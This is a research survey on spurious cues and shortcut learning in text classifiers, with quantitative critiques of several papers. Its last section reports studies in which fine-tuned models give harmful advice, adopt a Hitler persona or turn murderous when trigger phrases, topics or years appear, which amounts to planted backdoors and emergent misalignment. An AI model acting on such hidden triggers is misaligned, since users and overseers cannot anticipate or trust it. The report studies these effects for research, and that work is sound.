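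Gender gaps remained, however, when De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted similar words, probably because their task was different. Nurses and professors write about such different work that a classifier has little use for weak hints like "husband" once the pronouns are gone. With 28 occupations, including physician and surgeon, those hints can still decide close cases.

One commenter on the post concedes that deleting gendered words works as well as SHIFT on these biographies, and worries that SHIFT may work only because it amounts to the same deletion. If so, it would fail wherever deletion fails. The commenter adds that SHIFT still has the advantage that it can reveal a cue nobody had noticed.

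Most later uses of the method don't test that advantage. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) turned SHIFT into a score for comparing autoencoders:

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{abl}}-A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}}-A_{\text{base}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased classifier's accuracy, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy after zeroing features, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended label. The Pythia result before retraining would score $(88.5-61.9)/(93.0-61.9)$, or about 0.86. *SAEBench* (2025) applies the score to the biographies and Amazon reviews. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) also uses it, with product category as the intended label for the reviews and sentiment as the spurious one. These benchmarks can use a probe trained to predict gender to choose which features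 to zero. The resulting score measures how cleanly an autoencoder separates gender from profession, but it requires gender labels and a cue that someone has already identified.

### Countries that give away a writer's native language

People who write in English as a second language leave traces of their native language, for instance in their use of prepositions. They also write about their home countries, so a classifier can easily guess their native language from the topic without learning those traces. Kumar, Wintner and colleagues (2019), in *Topics to Avoid*, trained a recurrent network to tell ten native languages apart in about 260,000 posts from Reddit forums about Europe. It classified 52.5% of new posts from these forums correctly, but only 25.7% of posts from unrelated forums.

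Kumar and colleagues looked for the words most over-represented in each language group, which for Finnish included "Helsinki", "sauna" and "Nokia". Masking the top 20 words in the test posts lowered accuracy on the Europe forums from 52.5% to 32.8%, and masking the top 200 lowered it only slightly more, to 28.5%. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found a much smaller effect when they masked ten words per concept, but many of their words were rare, whereas those masked by Kumar and colleagues include names as common as "Finland".

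The remedy also avoids a hand-written list. Let $lo(w,y)$ be the log-odds score of word $w$ for language $y$, which is high when the word is unusually common in that group. Kumar and colleagues turn the scores into one "topic" per language by setting $p(w\mid y)$ proportional to $\sigma(lo(w,y))$, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With equally many posts per language, a post $x$ with words $w_1,\dots,w_n$ then has the topic distribution

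$$p(y\mid x) \propto \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(w_i\mid y)$$

Suppose "sauna" is four times as likely under the Finnish topic as under the Swedish one, and "Stockholm" is half as likely. Based on these two words alone, a post containing both would be twice as likely to belong to the Finnish topic as to the Swedish one.

The scores don't separate topic words from genuine signs of a writer's native language. For example, the German list contains "also", which probably reflects how Germans write English. Removing everything the scores capture would therefore remove some of the evidence the classifier is supposed to use.

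Next, Kumar and colleagues train a second network, the adversary, to recover the topic distribution $t$ from the classifier's internal representation $h(x)$. Training alternates between two objectives:

$$\min_{\text{adv}}\ \text{CE}(\text{adv}(h(x)),\,t)$$

$$\min_{c,h}\ \text{CE}(c(h(x)),\,y)+\text{CE}(\text{adv}(h(x)),\,U)$$

CE is cross-entropy, which penalises predictions that differ from a target. The classifier $c$ predicts the language, and $U$ gives every topic the same probability. In the first stage, the adversary learns to predict the topic while $h$ stays fixed. In the second stage, $h$ changes until the adversary can do no better than a uniform guess, while $c$ must still identify the language.

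This failed with a single adversary because $h$ encoded the topic in a different form, and the retrained adversary could recover it again. Kumar and colleagues therefore add a new adversary in each round, keep the old ones, and train $h$ against all of them.

They tested the method on the Reddit posts and on essays that speakers of eleven languages wrote for an English exam. For the essays, they held out one essay question at a time as the new topic.

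| Training | Reddit, Europe forums | Reddit, other forums | Essays, known questions | Essays, new question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.5% | 25.7% | 62.0% | 58.3% |
| Several adversaries | 48.8% | 22.9% | 61.9% | 60.4% |
| One adversary, trained at the same time | 22.5% | 15.7% | 12.7% | 13.6% |
| Hand-chosen style features | 21.2% | 18.5% | 55.3% | 50.9% |

On the essays, the method raised accuracy on new questions by about two points with almost no downside. On Reddit, it did better than the other remedies but worse than ordinary training, even in the other forums, where it should have helped.

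The ordinary classifier had led only because of the top 20 words. Once these were hidden in posts from the other forums, it fell to 21.0% and the adversarial version to 21.6%. Swedes evidently mention Sweden in other forums too, but less often, so the cue was weaker there but still helpful. In a reversed test set, where people wrote about countries other than their own, the adversarial version would probably have done better.

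The adversaries reduced reliance on country names but did not end it. Masking the top 20 words lowered the adversarial version's score on the Europe forums by about 10 points, half the drop seen after ordinary training. "Greece", "Romania" and "Finland" were still among its top words on a gradient-based measure of word importance.

The experiment provides little evidence about how shortcuts generalise to new phrasings. The network learned its word embeddings from scratch and treated all words outside its vocabulary as a single unknown token, so it could not connect "Stockholm" with a Swedish town missing from its training posts. The biography classifier, by contrast, had pretrained embeddings that could connect "mother" with "she". A pretrained model would make the problem harder, since its shortcut could extend to names that no log-odds table contains.

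### The tone of false news

*Truth over Tricks* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested misinformation detectors on 16 datasets. In one experiment, the researchers left the texts unchanged and controlled only which ones the detectors trained on. Separate classifiers first labelled every text for sentiment, style, topic and perplexity (how predictable its wording is to a language model). The training data might then pair misinformation mostly with negative sentiment and real news with positive sentiment, with the pairing reversed in the test set. In the full datasets, these properties were mostly distributed similarly across false and real texts, so the strong link between a property and whether a text was false came from the selection.

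Wan and colleagues compared this with random training sets of the same size. For DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, the average drop was about 9 points for topic and for style, and more than 20 for sentiment and perplexity. On Pheme, a collection of Twitter rumours, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 31.0% when sentiment was the cue.

Accuracy rose in seven of the 64 comparisons. Wan and colleagues suggest that the cue sometimes matches the correct label. Chance is at least as likely an explanation, because many of the accuracies are simple fractions such as 4/7 and 8/9, which suggests that the test sets were very small.

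In a second experiment, Llama 3 planted cues by rewriting the texts, for example to make them positive or negative, formal or informal, or simple or complex in vocabulary. BERT's average accuracy on the reversed sets was between 7% and 9% for these cues, compared with 78.1% in the standard setting. Rewriting texts as if by a young or old author, or by a man or a woman, lowered accuracy by only four or five points. But human judges could hardly tell which kind of author Llama had imitated, so there may have been little cue to learn.

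Llama 3 and Mistral were also used as detectors, with instructions but no training on these datasets. Their accuracy barely changed, which Wan and colleagues attribute to a deeper grasp of meaning. A simpler explanation is that the models couldn't learn the link because they weren't trained on the data containing it. Their accuracy was also low from the start, at 58.8% for Llama 3 and 53.9% for Mistral.

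Training on sentiment-rewritten news also made DeBERTa up to 26.7% better at classifying sentiment in two unrelated datasets, neither of which consisted of news rewritten by Llama. This is the best evidence in these three tasks that a shortcut extends beyond its original texts. Wan and colleagues kept DeBERTa's embeddings frozen, so the ability must have come largely from pretraining, and the new layers only had to learn to use it. But many ordinary sentiment words presumably occur in both the news and the new datasets, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of held-out words.

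### Rewriting the cue away

The proposed remedy is to rewrite every text with a language model, both before training and before each prediction. Wan and colleagues tried paraphrasing, summarising, and rewriting the text to be neutral. The table shows BERT's average accuracy on the reversed sets.

| Planted cue | No remedy | Paraphrase | Summary | Neutral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General rewriting | 17.3% | 38.8% | 44.1% | 29.9% |
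| Sentiment | 9.1% | 14.7% | 40.0% | 34.9% |
| Tone | 8.8% | 58.6% | 55.9% | 57.1% |
| Word choice | 7.0% | 63.4% | 45.2% | 49.1% |

Paraphrasing a text removes most of a vocabulary cue but keeps nearly all of a sentiment cue, because a faithful paraphrase of an angry text is still angry. To remove a family of cues defined by meaning, a developer therefore needs a rewrite that changes or drops that meaning, such as a summary.

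Wan and colleagues report relative improvements of up to 838%, but from very low starting accuracies. With sentiment as the cue, BERT reaches only 40% accuracy even with the best single remedy, which is worse than guessing would be if true and false texts were equally common. Combining remedies can help. On a dataset about vaccines, DeBERTa reached 69.2% with neutral rewriting followed by a summary, compared with 44.8% with neutral rewriting alone. The rewriting slightly lowered accuracy where there was little cue to remove, as with the imitated authors.

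### When a spurious cue is informative

In all three tasks, the cue can be real evidence for the label. A nurse is more likely than a surgeon to be a woman, and someone who keeps mentioning Sweden may well be Swedish. Marks and colleagues accept this, but argue that a signal such as gender is a problem because nobody intended the classifier to use it, however well it predicts the label. For Veitch and colleagues, too, whether a cue is spurious depends on the analyst's purpose.

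Another commenter on *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* objects that data reflecting reality can't reasonably be called biased, and that a model that has lost true information may behave unpredictably. The objection is weak against the SHIFT experiment, because its training data contained no male nurses or female professors and so didn't reflect any real population. It applies better to the full set of biographies, where the imbalances come from the web. De-Arteaga and colleagues object there to the consequences of using gender, because few surgeons are women and a recruiter who relied on the classifier would find even fewer of them.

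They also point out that the remaining differences between men's and women's biographies may reflect different specialisms within an occupation. For example, a gynaecologist's biography may mention "women" because they are the patients. The same word can be a proxy for gender in one biography and relevant to the task in another, and deleting a fixed list of words cannot separate the two uses.

Whether topic is a spurious cue to an author's native language depends on the purpose of the classification. A linguist studying how Swedish shapes a person's English has to exclude mentions of Stockholm. An investigator trying to find out where an anonymous author comes from would keep them, and would do better with the ordinary classifier on the Reddit posts.

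Wan and colleagues count sentiment as spurious because an angry tone doesn't make a claim false, though they acknowledge that sentiment has improved earlier detectors. Sentiment is also unreliable because it is easy to change. They changed the tone of texts with only a short instruction to Llama 3, and anyone who spreads misinformation can do the same.

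## Which of two cues a classifier follows: 37 features in 1,326 contests

When Marks and colleagues trained a classifier only on male professors and female nurses, gender and profession fitted the labels equally well, and the classifier mostly followed gender. In 2026, a researcher posted the results of many similar contests on the forum LessWrong. Each contest trains a classifier on texts in which two features occur together, then separates the features to see which one it learned. The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, an open language model.

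### Four kinds of text from two features

One contest pairs language (Spanish or English) with content (code or prose):

| | Code | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | training, label X | test |
| English | test | training, label Y |

The model trains on Spanish code labelled X and English prose labelled Y, so either feature predicts the label perfectly. It will then put Spanish prose in X if it has learned to classify by language, or in Y if it has learned to recognise code. Qwen classified by language, so it put Spanish prose in X.

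The prompt says only that each passage belongs to one of two categories, X or Y. Either feature can count as the spurious cue, depending on what a developer wants to detect, and the two test cells form a reversed test set in either case.

Researchers have used smaller versions of this design before. *ROSE* (2022) proposes a fine-tuning method and tests it on sentences where a grammatical construction coincides in training with the sentence's length or the words it contains. The method made models rely more on grammar than ordinary fine-tuning did.

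The 37 features in the newer experiment range from a planted nonsense string to sycophancy. They form 666 pairs, of which 663 gave usable grids. The author combined the features in each usable pair in two ways (for example, Spanish code against English prose, then English code against Spanish prose), which makes 1,326 contests. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the passages, a script added the fixed strings, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked each passage for both features separately. Both categories drew on the same pool of topics.

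### From log-odds to a strength score

For each test cell, the author averaged the log-odds in favour of the label that one of the two features predicts. Suppose a classifier gives Spanish prose a 98% chance of label X and English code a 90% chance of label Y. Both answers follow the language. The log-odds are $\ln(0.98/0.02)=3.89$ and $\ln(0.90/0.10)=2.20$, so language wins by

$$D=\frac{3.89+2.20}{2}\approx 3.0$$

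nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If $D$ were negative, code would have won.

Each feature then gets a single number, its strength $s$, chosen so that

$$D(A,B)\approx s_A-s_B$$

holds as closely as possible for all pairs at once. This resembles the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts the result of a game. An invented example with three features shows the fit:

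| Contest | Measured margin | Margin from fitted strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Language against code | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Code against hedging | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Language against hedging | 5.6 | 5.4 |

No three strengths can reproduce the measured margins exactly, because 3.0 and 2.0 don't add up to 5.6. The least-squares solution spreads the error evenly and gives hedging a strength of 0, code 2.2 and language 5.4. Only the differences matter, so adding 10 to all three strengths wouldn't change the predicted margins.

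To test the score, the author left out one pair at a time, fitted the strengths to the rest and predicted the missing result. In the example, the first two rows would predict a margin of 5.0 for the third. The predicted winner was correct for 92.4% of pairs under fine-tuning and 96.5% under probing, compared with 50% for guessing. When one feature beat a second and the second beat a third, the first also beat the third in 98.4% of cases under fine-tuning and 99.7% under probing. Passage length alone predicted the winner only 53% of the time.

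Some apparent ties are probably failed training runs. When two features had similar strengths, about 40% of the fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave nearly every text the same label. If a model labels every text X with log-odds of 8, it scores +8 for language on Spanish prose and −8 on English code. These scores average to zero, as they would for two evenly matched features.

### Why probes and fine-tuned models disagree

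The winner of a contest can depend on how one builds the classifier. Fine-tuning changes all of Qwen's weights, while the main probe is a linear classifier fitted to the unchanged model's activations, averaged over every token in the passage. The two methods' rankings of the 37 features had a correlation of 0.63, which the author calls weak. The correlation had been 0.87 on the first 21 features the author tried. The later additions included planted strings and behaviours such as lying, and these caused most of the disagreement.

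A short derivation explains how the probe chooses. Suppose the average activation of a passage is $b\pm u\pm v$, where $b$ is the same for all passages, $u$ stands for the language and $v$ for code. Spanish code then sits at $b+u+v$ and English prose at $b-u-v$. A simple probe measures position along the line between them, which has the direction $u+v$. For Spanish prose, at $b+u-v$, the score relative to the midpoint is

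$$(u-v)\cdot(u+v)=\|u\|^2-\|v\|^2$$

The probe therefore follows whichever feature moves the average activation further. If $u$ has length 3 and $v$ has length 2, the probe follows language, by a margin of $9-4=5$. Reversing how the two features are paired gives the same result, and in the experiment this reversal rarely affected probes.

It did sometimes affect fine-tuning. Qwen followed mood after training on confident, happy texts against hedged, sad ones, but followed confidence after training on confident, sad texts against hedged, happy ones. The author could not find out why. For such pairs, a single strength score for each feature cannot predict both results.

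A planted string, such as the word "walnut" inserted once, hardly moves an average taken over a whole passage, so the probe tends to follow the other feature. Fine-tuning used such strings much more than their effect on the average would predict. The author tentatively suggests that a fine-tuned model can learn to attend to one telling token wherever it occurs. Activations at the final token of the prompt, where Qwen is about to answer, fit this explanation. Differences in these activations correlated at 0.85 with the fine-tuning strengths, compared with 0.63 for the passage average.

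The derivation also has a consequence for cue families, though nobody has tested it. Suppose country names go with one label and city names with the other. In the earlier linear model of phrase vectors, let the shared part be $s$ for countries and $-s$ for cities, with $r$ again the squared length of a private part relative to that of $s$. If training uses $k$ names from each family, the strength of the cue in a simple probe is

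$$\|s\|^2\left(1+\frac{r}{2k}\right)$$

for a trained name, but only $\|s\|^2$ for a held-out one. With $r=9$ and one name on each side, that is 5.5 against 1. If the intended feature has a strength of 3 in the same units, the probe follows the cue when it meets the trained name and the intended feature when it meets a new one. With 15 names on each side, the trained names have a strength of only 1.3, and the intended feature wins either way. A contest that tests only trained phrases can thus name a different winner from one that tests held-out phrases.

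### Features with many wordings

Several of the 37 features resemble cue families. Writers can hedge with "might", "perhaps" or "it seems", and can set a passage in time with a year, a season or a clock time. Medical subject matter is a topic in the sense used earlier, and asides in brackets have only their form in common. Other features have a single wording, such as a fixed opening sentence or one particular emoji.

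A feature can be strong even when its wording varies. Language was among the strongest features, although it appears in different words in every passage. So was leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits throughout. Both affect almost the entire text, and their strength is consistent with the large effects that Zhou and colleagues found for style.

Lying, sycophancy, harmful advice and references to being an AI were among the weakest of the 37 features. In one contest, the emotional training texts made false claims and the flat ones were truthful. The model was then tested on a passage that claimed, in a flat tone, that underground clockwork engines cause the tides. It assigned the label for flat, truthful texts with log-odds of 5.6, or about 270 to 1. Emotional tone shows in the wording, but no particular vocabulary marks a lie, so recognising one requires knowledge of the subject.

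References to being an AI are closer to the sparse cue families that researchers have planted in other studies, because a passage needs only one reference and the wording can vary. They may be weak because a brief cue loses strength when its wording varies, or because of how Claude worked them into the passages. One could separate these explanations by entering "honestly" in the contests as a fixed word and then as a set of synonyms.

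The experiment held out combinations of features but not paraphrases, so the expressions in the held-out cells may well have occurred in training. The same design could easily be adapted to train on some hedges and test on others.

### Changing the winner

The author also tried naming the intended feature in the prompt. One instruction was to sort passages by how many specific figures they contain and ignore everything else. In the large majority of cases, this shifted fine-tuned models towards the named feature, usually even when they had been favouring the other feature. Probe results on the passage barely changed, although the instruction came before the passage and could have influenced how the model represented it. Naming a feature seems to change Qwen's answer much more than its representation of the passage.

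Unlike inoculation prompting, this method apparently keeps the instruction in the prompt at test time, so some of the gain may come from Qwen following the instruction during the test.

Making the losing feature more intense also helped it much more in fine-tuned models than in probes. For example, when every sentence of a passage was a blatant lie, the fine-tuned models' margins shifted somewhat toward lying. Across features, the average gain was 3.7 nats for fine-tuned models and 0.22 for probes. The gain in fine-tuned models was enough to change the winner in 58% of their close contests, but many margins were 10 to 30 nats.

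Another remedy is to break the link between the two features in the training data. The author added one of the two missing cells, such as Spanish prose with the label Y, and left English code for testing. This gave the intended result in 69% of cases, and usually failed when the unwanted feature was more than about 12.7 nats stronger than the intended one. One reason it can fail is that the three training cells also fit a wrong rule, which answers X only for texts that are both Spanish and code, and so misclassifies English code.

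### How far to trust the ranking

The author designed the experiments and wrote the text, but AI agents (an automated research system and Claude Code) ran the experiments and sometimes misinterpreted instructions. The author spot-checked the passages and whether the code reproduced the main numbers, but did not review the code in detail. The author estimates about an 80% chance that the overall story is correct, and thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong.

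Their biggest concern is the generated data, since a flaw in how Claude wrote the passages could affect every model in the same way. This concern remains even though the ranking held up well across four other models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, with correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 for probes and 0.82 to 0.92 for fine-tuning. The weakness of the lying feature also depends partly on model size. In Qwen3.6-27B, all the safety-related features were stronger under fine-tuning, harmful advice most clearly, and naming worked even for lying.

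### Does modelling the text itself protect a classifier?

The classifiers in these contests are discriminative, which means that they learn the probability of a label given the text. A generative classifier learns the probability of the text given each label, and picks the label that makes the text most likely:

$$\hat y=\arg\max_y\; p(y)\prod_i p(x_i\mid x_{<i},y)$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th token and $x_{<i}$ is the tokens before it. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, argue that generative classification helps against shortcuts. A discriminative classifier that already gets most examples right with a cue has little left to learn from those examples. A generative classifier has to predict every token, so it must also learn the features that belong to the task.

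Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Generative vs Discriminative?* on short film-review sentences from SST-2. They used Claude Sonnet 3.5 to rewrite the sentences in Generation Z slang or Shakespearean style while preserving the sentiment. In the training data, they paired slang with positive reviews and Shakespearean style with negative ones, at rates from 50/50 (no link) to 90/10. In the test set, style was random. They compared BERT with a generative classifier built on GPT-2, measuring accuracy on the worst-classified of the four combinations of style and sentiment.

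At 90/10, this worst-group accuracy was about 27% for BERT and close to zero for GPT-2. The gap grew steadily as the link between style and sentiment got stronger, which is the best evidence that GPT-2 relied more on style. But GPT-2 was already behind at 50/50, where style doesn't predict sentiment, so part of the gap has another cause. The reported overall accuracy of about 90% for both models can't come from a test set with four equal groups, because zero accuracy in one group would limit overall accuracy to 75%. It presumably comes from data in which style mostly agreed with sentiment.

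Bayes' rule helps to explain why a classifier that models the text can still follow a spurious cue. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, generative and discriminative classifiers would give the same probabilities, and both would use the style. At 90/10, with equally many positive and negative reviews, slang makes a positive label nine times as likely as a negative one, which is worth $\ln 9\approx 2.2$ nats. An imperfect generative model can count this evidence more than once. If it makes each of 30 words 0.2 nats more probable under the positive label, the style adds up to 6 nats and can outweigh a clearly negative phrase. After a few slang words, a perfect model would give more slang a high probability under either label, so later slang words would add little evidence. This explanation is an inference rather than a result from either paper, but if it is right, cues that run through a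 whole text would be especially troublesome for generative classifiers.

The two teams also reached opposite results on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled toxic or harmless, where mentions of groups such as Muslims or women act as cues. Li and colleagues trained transformers of the same design both ways. Worst-group accuracy was 61.4% for the generative version and 35.7% for the discriminative one, though overall accuracy was lower, at 79.8% against 91.4%. Kasa and colleagues found lower worst-group accuracy for the generative classifier at every size:

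| Classifier | 3.3 million parameters | 30 million | 120 million | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, discriminative | 38.1% | 43.3% | 42.2% | 44.8% |
| GPT-2, generative | 0% | 27.1% | 36.7% | 32.8% |
| GPT-2, predicts the label after the text | 3.8% | 52.9% | 54.0% | 40.6% |

The zero probably comes from that model calling every comment harmless, rather than from a shortcut. If 88.6% of the comments were harmless, a classifier that did this would get the model's overall accuracy of 88.6% and weighted F1 score of .833.

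How readily a classifier calls a comment toxic may also explain some of the disagreement at larger sizes. A classifier that flags more comments catches more of the toxic ones in every group but makes more mistakes on the harmless majority, which would fit Li and colleagues' result for generative classifiers. They selected models by accuracy averaged equally over both labels, whereas Kasa and colleagues used weighted F1, which gives the harmless majority more influence. But across many training runs, Li and colleagues also found that generative classifiers had better worst-group accuracy at a given overall accuracy, so this is unlikely to be the full explanation.

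Experiments on artificial data suggest that which cue a classifier follows depends on how reliably the intended feature predicts the label. Li and colleagues and Kasa and colleagues both used a spurious cue that agreed with the label 90% of the time. Li and colleagues found that a simple generative method almost ignored the cue after 16 examples when the intended feature varied little within each label, but did worse than its discriminative counterpart when that feature varied more. Kasa and colleagues object that the method's assumptions matched the artificial data unusually well. They instead compared a generative and a discriminative neural network, both small and nearly equal in size, and the generative one had lower worst-group accuracy.

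In the last row of the table, GPT-2 learns to predict the text and then the label, and needs only one pass to classify. Kasa and colleagues suggest that this arrangement protects against shortcuts because the model doesn't have to score the full text under each label. GPT-2 trained this way beat BERT at two of the four sizes. Li and colleagues had tried the same arrangement on the same comments and found no benefit. Worst-group accuracy was 35.4%, compared with 35.7% when they trained on the label alone.

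## Rewording a learned cue in generative language models

The models in this section write text instead of choosing a label, so results from them apply to classifiers only by analogy. The cue is a phrase or a sentence form in the prompt, and the learned response is a way of answering, such as giving harmful advice. The analogy is useful because researchers reworded the cue directly and used newer models than BERT.

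### Sentence forms tied to a subject

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, tested whether language models link the grammatical form of a question to its subject area. By form they mean the sequence of parts of speech, so the cue belongs to the sentence-form kind of family. They reword "Where is Paris located?", to which the answer is "France", in four ways:

| Version | Example | Form | Meaning |
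|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | "Whereabouts is Paris situated?" | kept | kept |
| Antonym | "Where is Paris undefined?" | kept | broken |
| Disfluent | "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" | kept | broken |
| Paraphrase | "Can you tell me where to find Paris?" | changed | kept |

A model that relies on form should still answer "France" to the antonym and disfluent versions, but not to a paraphrase. But a model could also answer "France" to any question that mentions "Paris" because it has memorised an association between the two names. To check for this, Shaib and colleagues also put each pair of names into a sentence form from another subject area.

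Researchers fine-tuned OLMo 2, a family of open models, on 21,606 sentences in which each kind of fact had its own form. For example, a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" its country. The table shows accuracy first with the form that matches the fact, then with a form from another area.

| Version | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
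| As trained | 0.93 / 0.42 | 0.92 / 0.51 | 0.94 / 0.40 |
| Synonym | 0.91 / 0.40 | 0.91 / 0.43 | 0.93 / 0.42 |
| Antonym | 0.90 / 0.41 | 0.90 / 0.49 | 0.93 / 0.56 |
| Disfluent | 0.24 / 0.25 | 0.22 / 0.27 | 0.13 / 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.63 | 0.84 / 0.50 |

Using another area's form cut accuracy by 41 to 54 points, so the models had not simply memorised which names go together. Replacing words with their antonyms barely changed accuracy, and Shaib and colleagues conclude that form can override meaning.

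However, the disfluent version has the same sequence of parts of speech as the trained sentence, and accuracy on it still fell to between 0.13 and 0.24. The sequence alone was therefore not enough to maintain accuracy. Unlike random words, antonyms often occur in similar contexts and tend to have similar embeddings, so OLMo may have learned to respond to a set of related words in a familiar arrangement.

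Paraphrasing the sentences weakened their link to the subject areas less than expected, especially in the largest model. This 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.84 with a paraphrase of the matching sentence and 0.50 with a paraphrase of another area's sentence. If it had relied only on the exact wording, the two scores should have been about equal. It had apparently linked the subject area to something that the paraphrases kept, perhaps a few words.

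Shaib and colleagues also made the wording of the training sentences deliberately neutral, so their meaning does not indicate which fact to supply. For example, a film's director, genre and country of origin would all fit a sentence about what the film is "associated" with. In this dataset, a sentence's form was often the best evidence of what it asked for. The experiment therefore shows that OLMo can learn to link a form to a type of fact, but not that it would follow that link over the meaning of a clear question.

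### The same test on larger models

Shaib and colleagues then tested finished models with instructions from FlanV2, a public training collection. One task was to judge the sentiment of tweets. When the instructions were reworded with synonyms, three of the four models were less accurate with instructions from "another area" than with matching ones. Accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.48 for OLMo 2 7B, from 1.00 to 0.44 for GPT-4o-mini and from 0.69 to 0.36 for GPT-4o. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.33 with both kinds of instruction.

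These drops are weaker evidence than those in the fine-tuning experiment because the researchers didn't know which instructions the models had seen with which texts. Instead, they counted an instruction as matching if the model answered correctly with its original wording. Suppose a model gets a tweet right with six instructions and wrong with four. It will probably also do better with synonyms of those six than with synonyms of the other four, whether or not it learned a spurious link in training. Models are sensitive to wording in any case. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that changes that preserve meaning can lower scores on widely used benchmarks by up to about 21%.

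The test sets also seem to have been very small, judging by Llama 4 Maverick's scores on the tweets, which are all multiples of one sixth for matching instructions and one ninth for the others. Shaib and colleagues call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because only OLMo 2 is known to have trained on these tasks. They did not test reasoning models.

Training data can accidentally link a cue to a response. Tülu 3, an open model, sometimes adds the phrase "I hope it is correct" to its answers to two-part maths problems. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) traced this habit to the fine-tuning data. Models trained without the phrase never used it on these problems, and changing the share of examples that contained it changed how often models used it.

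### "It quacks like a duck"

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. This behaviour can also depend on a cue. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, trained Qwen 2.5 14B only on harmful advice. Every training prompt included an instruction to start the answer with "it looks like a duck".

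Saxena then asked eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, each with either the original phrase or one of three new ones. GPT-4o scored the answers, and an answer counted as misaligned if it was harmful but coherent. The last two columns give approximate 95% margins of error, calculated for this report at two possible sample sizes.

| Phrase | Misaligned answers | Margin with 400 answers | Margin with 80 answers |
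|---|---|---|---|
| "it looks like a duck" (trained) | 17.5% | ±3.7 points | ±8.3 points |
| "it quacks like a duck" | 23.8% | ±4.2 | ±9.3 |
| "it walks like a duck" | 17.5% | ±3.7 | ±8.3 |
| "it's probably a duck" | 15.0% | ±3.5 | ±7.8 |

Without any such phrase, the rate was near zero. Saxena states that each condition had 400 answers and gives no confidence intervals. However, all four rates correspond to whole numbers of answers out of 80 (14, 19, 14 and 12), as do all the reported rates in similar experiments on financial and sports advice. This would be unlikely if each condition had 400 answers.

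The strength of the evidence that "quacks" worked better than the trained phrase depends on the sample size. With 400 answers per phrase, a gap of 6.3 points would arise by chance about 3% of the time. With 80, the gap is five answers and could easily be due to chance. Neither calculation accounts for differences between training runs or for all the answers coming from the same eight questions.

The new phrases clearly had an effect, even with only 80 answers. Saxena concludes that the model responds to the concept of duck-related instructions rather than to the exact wording. But all four phrases contain the word "duck" and apparently appeared in the same kind of instruction, so the model may have learned to respond to that word, or to any instruction to open with a set phrase. Testing a similar phrase from outside the family, such as "It looks like a goose", would have helped to distinguish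 these explanations. The phrases also come from one well-known saying, so pretraining may have linked them more closely than the members of an ordinary cue family.

In a related test on the same model, the cue was an instruction to put the answer between start and end tags. The model gave misaligned answers 21.8% of the time with the original wording, 11.2% and 10.0% with two rewordings that named the same tags, and less than 0.2% with no instruction. Rewording the instruction cut the rate by about half. That drop would be far too large to be chance with a sample of 400, which is consistent with these rates.

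### A topic without a shared word

*Conditional misalignment* provides better evidence of a response to a topic. Its authors fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes and contained something poisonous. The other recipes were harmless and had no fish. The model then gave no misaligned answers to ordinary open-ended questions, but some when the question mentioned fish or the sea:

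- 8.7% when the user was bored on a fishing trip, instead of on a road trip;
- 4.3% when the user wanted to make a quick buck "in the maritime industry";
- 1.4% when the user asked for guests for a seafood dinner party.

The question about the maritime industry isn't about recipes and doesn't contain the word "fish". The training data included many different fish dishes, so GPT-4o could learn what they had in common. The rates are low, but the rate for ordinary questions was zero, which suggests that the subject caused the difference.

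The same paper reports responses that followed wording more than meaning. GPT-4.1 learned to answer as Hitler from training data that included the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without an instruction, most of the trained models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler. The original instruction brought the persona back almost every time, and "Never adopt any unexpected characters" did so in a substantial share of answers, even though it means the opposite.

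With a different training instruction, which asked for answers that a well-known person from the 20th century might have given, only very similar instructions revived the persona. The source of the training answers also mattered. In an experiment with wrong answers to trivia questions, GPT-4.1 trained on its own answers gave no misaligned replies when told to answer correctly, but 11.6% of its replies were misaligned under the original instruction. *Conditional misalignment* therefore presents its Hitler persona results as examples of what can happen, not as a general rule.

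### New members of a series

In the experiments so far, a new phrase called for the same response as the trained one. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 a harder task, in which each cue had its own response. Each cue was a string of random digits with a US president's number in a fixed position, and the model learned to act like that president. For example, "57201609" contains 16, for Abraham Lincoln. The researchers left some presidents out of the training data and tested whether the model could identify them from their numbers.

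Some training runs succeeded and others failed, depending on the random seed. In the successful runs, accuracy on the held-out presidents rose quickly from 0.83, chance level on this test, to 1.00 during the second pass through the data. In the others, it stayed near chance. The training loss fell smoothly in both groups, so it did not show which models had learned the rule.

The held-out countries and cities were easier, since BERT only had to treat "Austria" like the countries it had seen. GPT-4.1 had to find the right digits, recognise that they gave a president's place in the sequence, and recall who that president was. It could not rely on similarity between the cues, because 16 is no more similar to Lincoln than 17 is.

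A new member of a series can also reverse the response. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the benevolent goals of the Terminator character in the later films. When the prompt gave the year as 1984, which was not in the training data, the model sometimes adopted the character's murderous goals from the first film, which is set in that year. If they had tested only for the trained behaviour, they would have recorded this as a failure to generalise.

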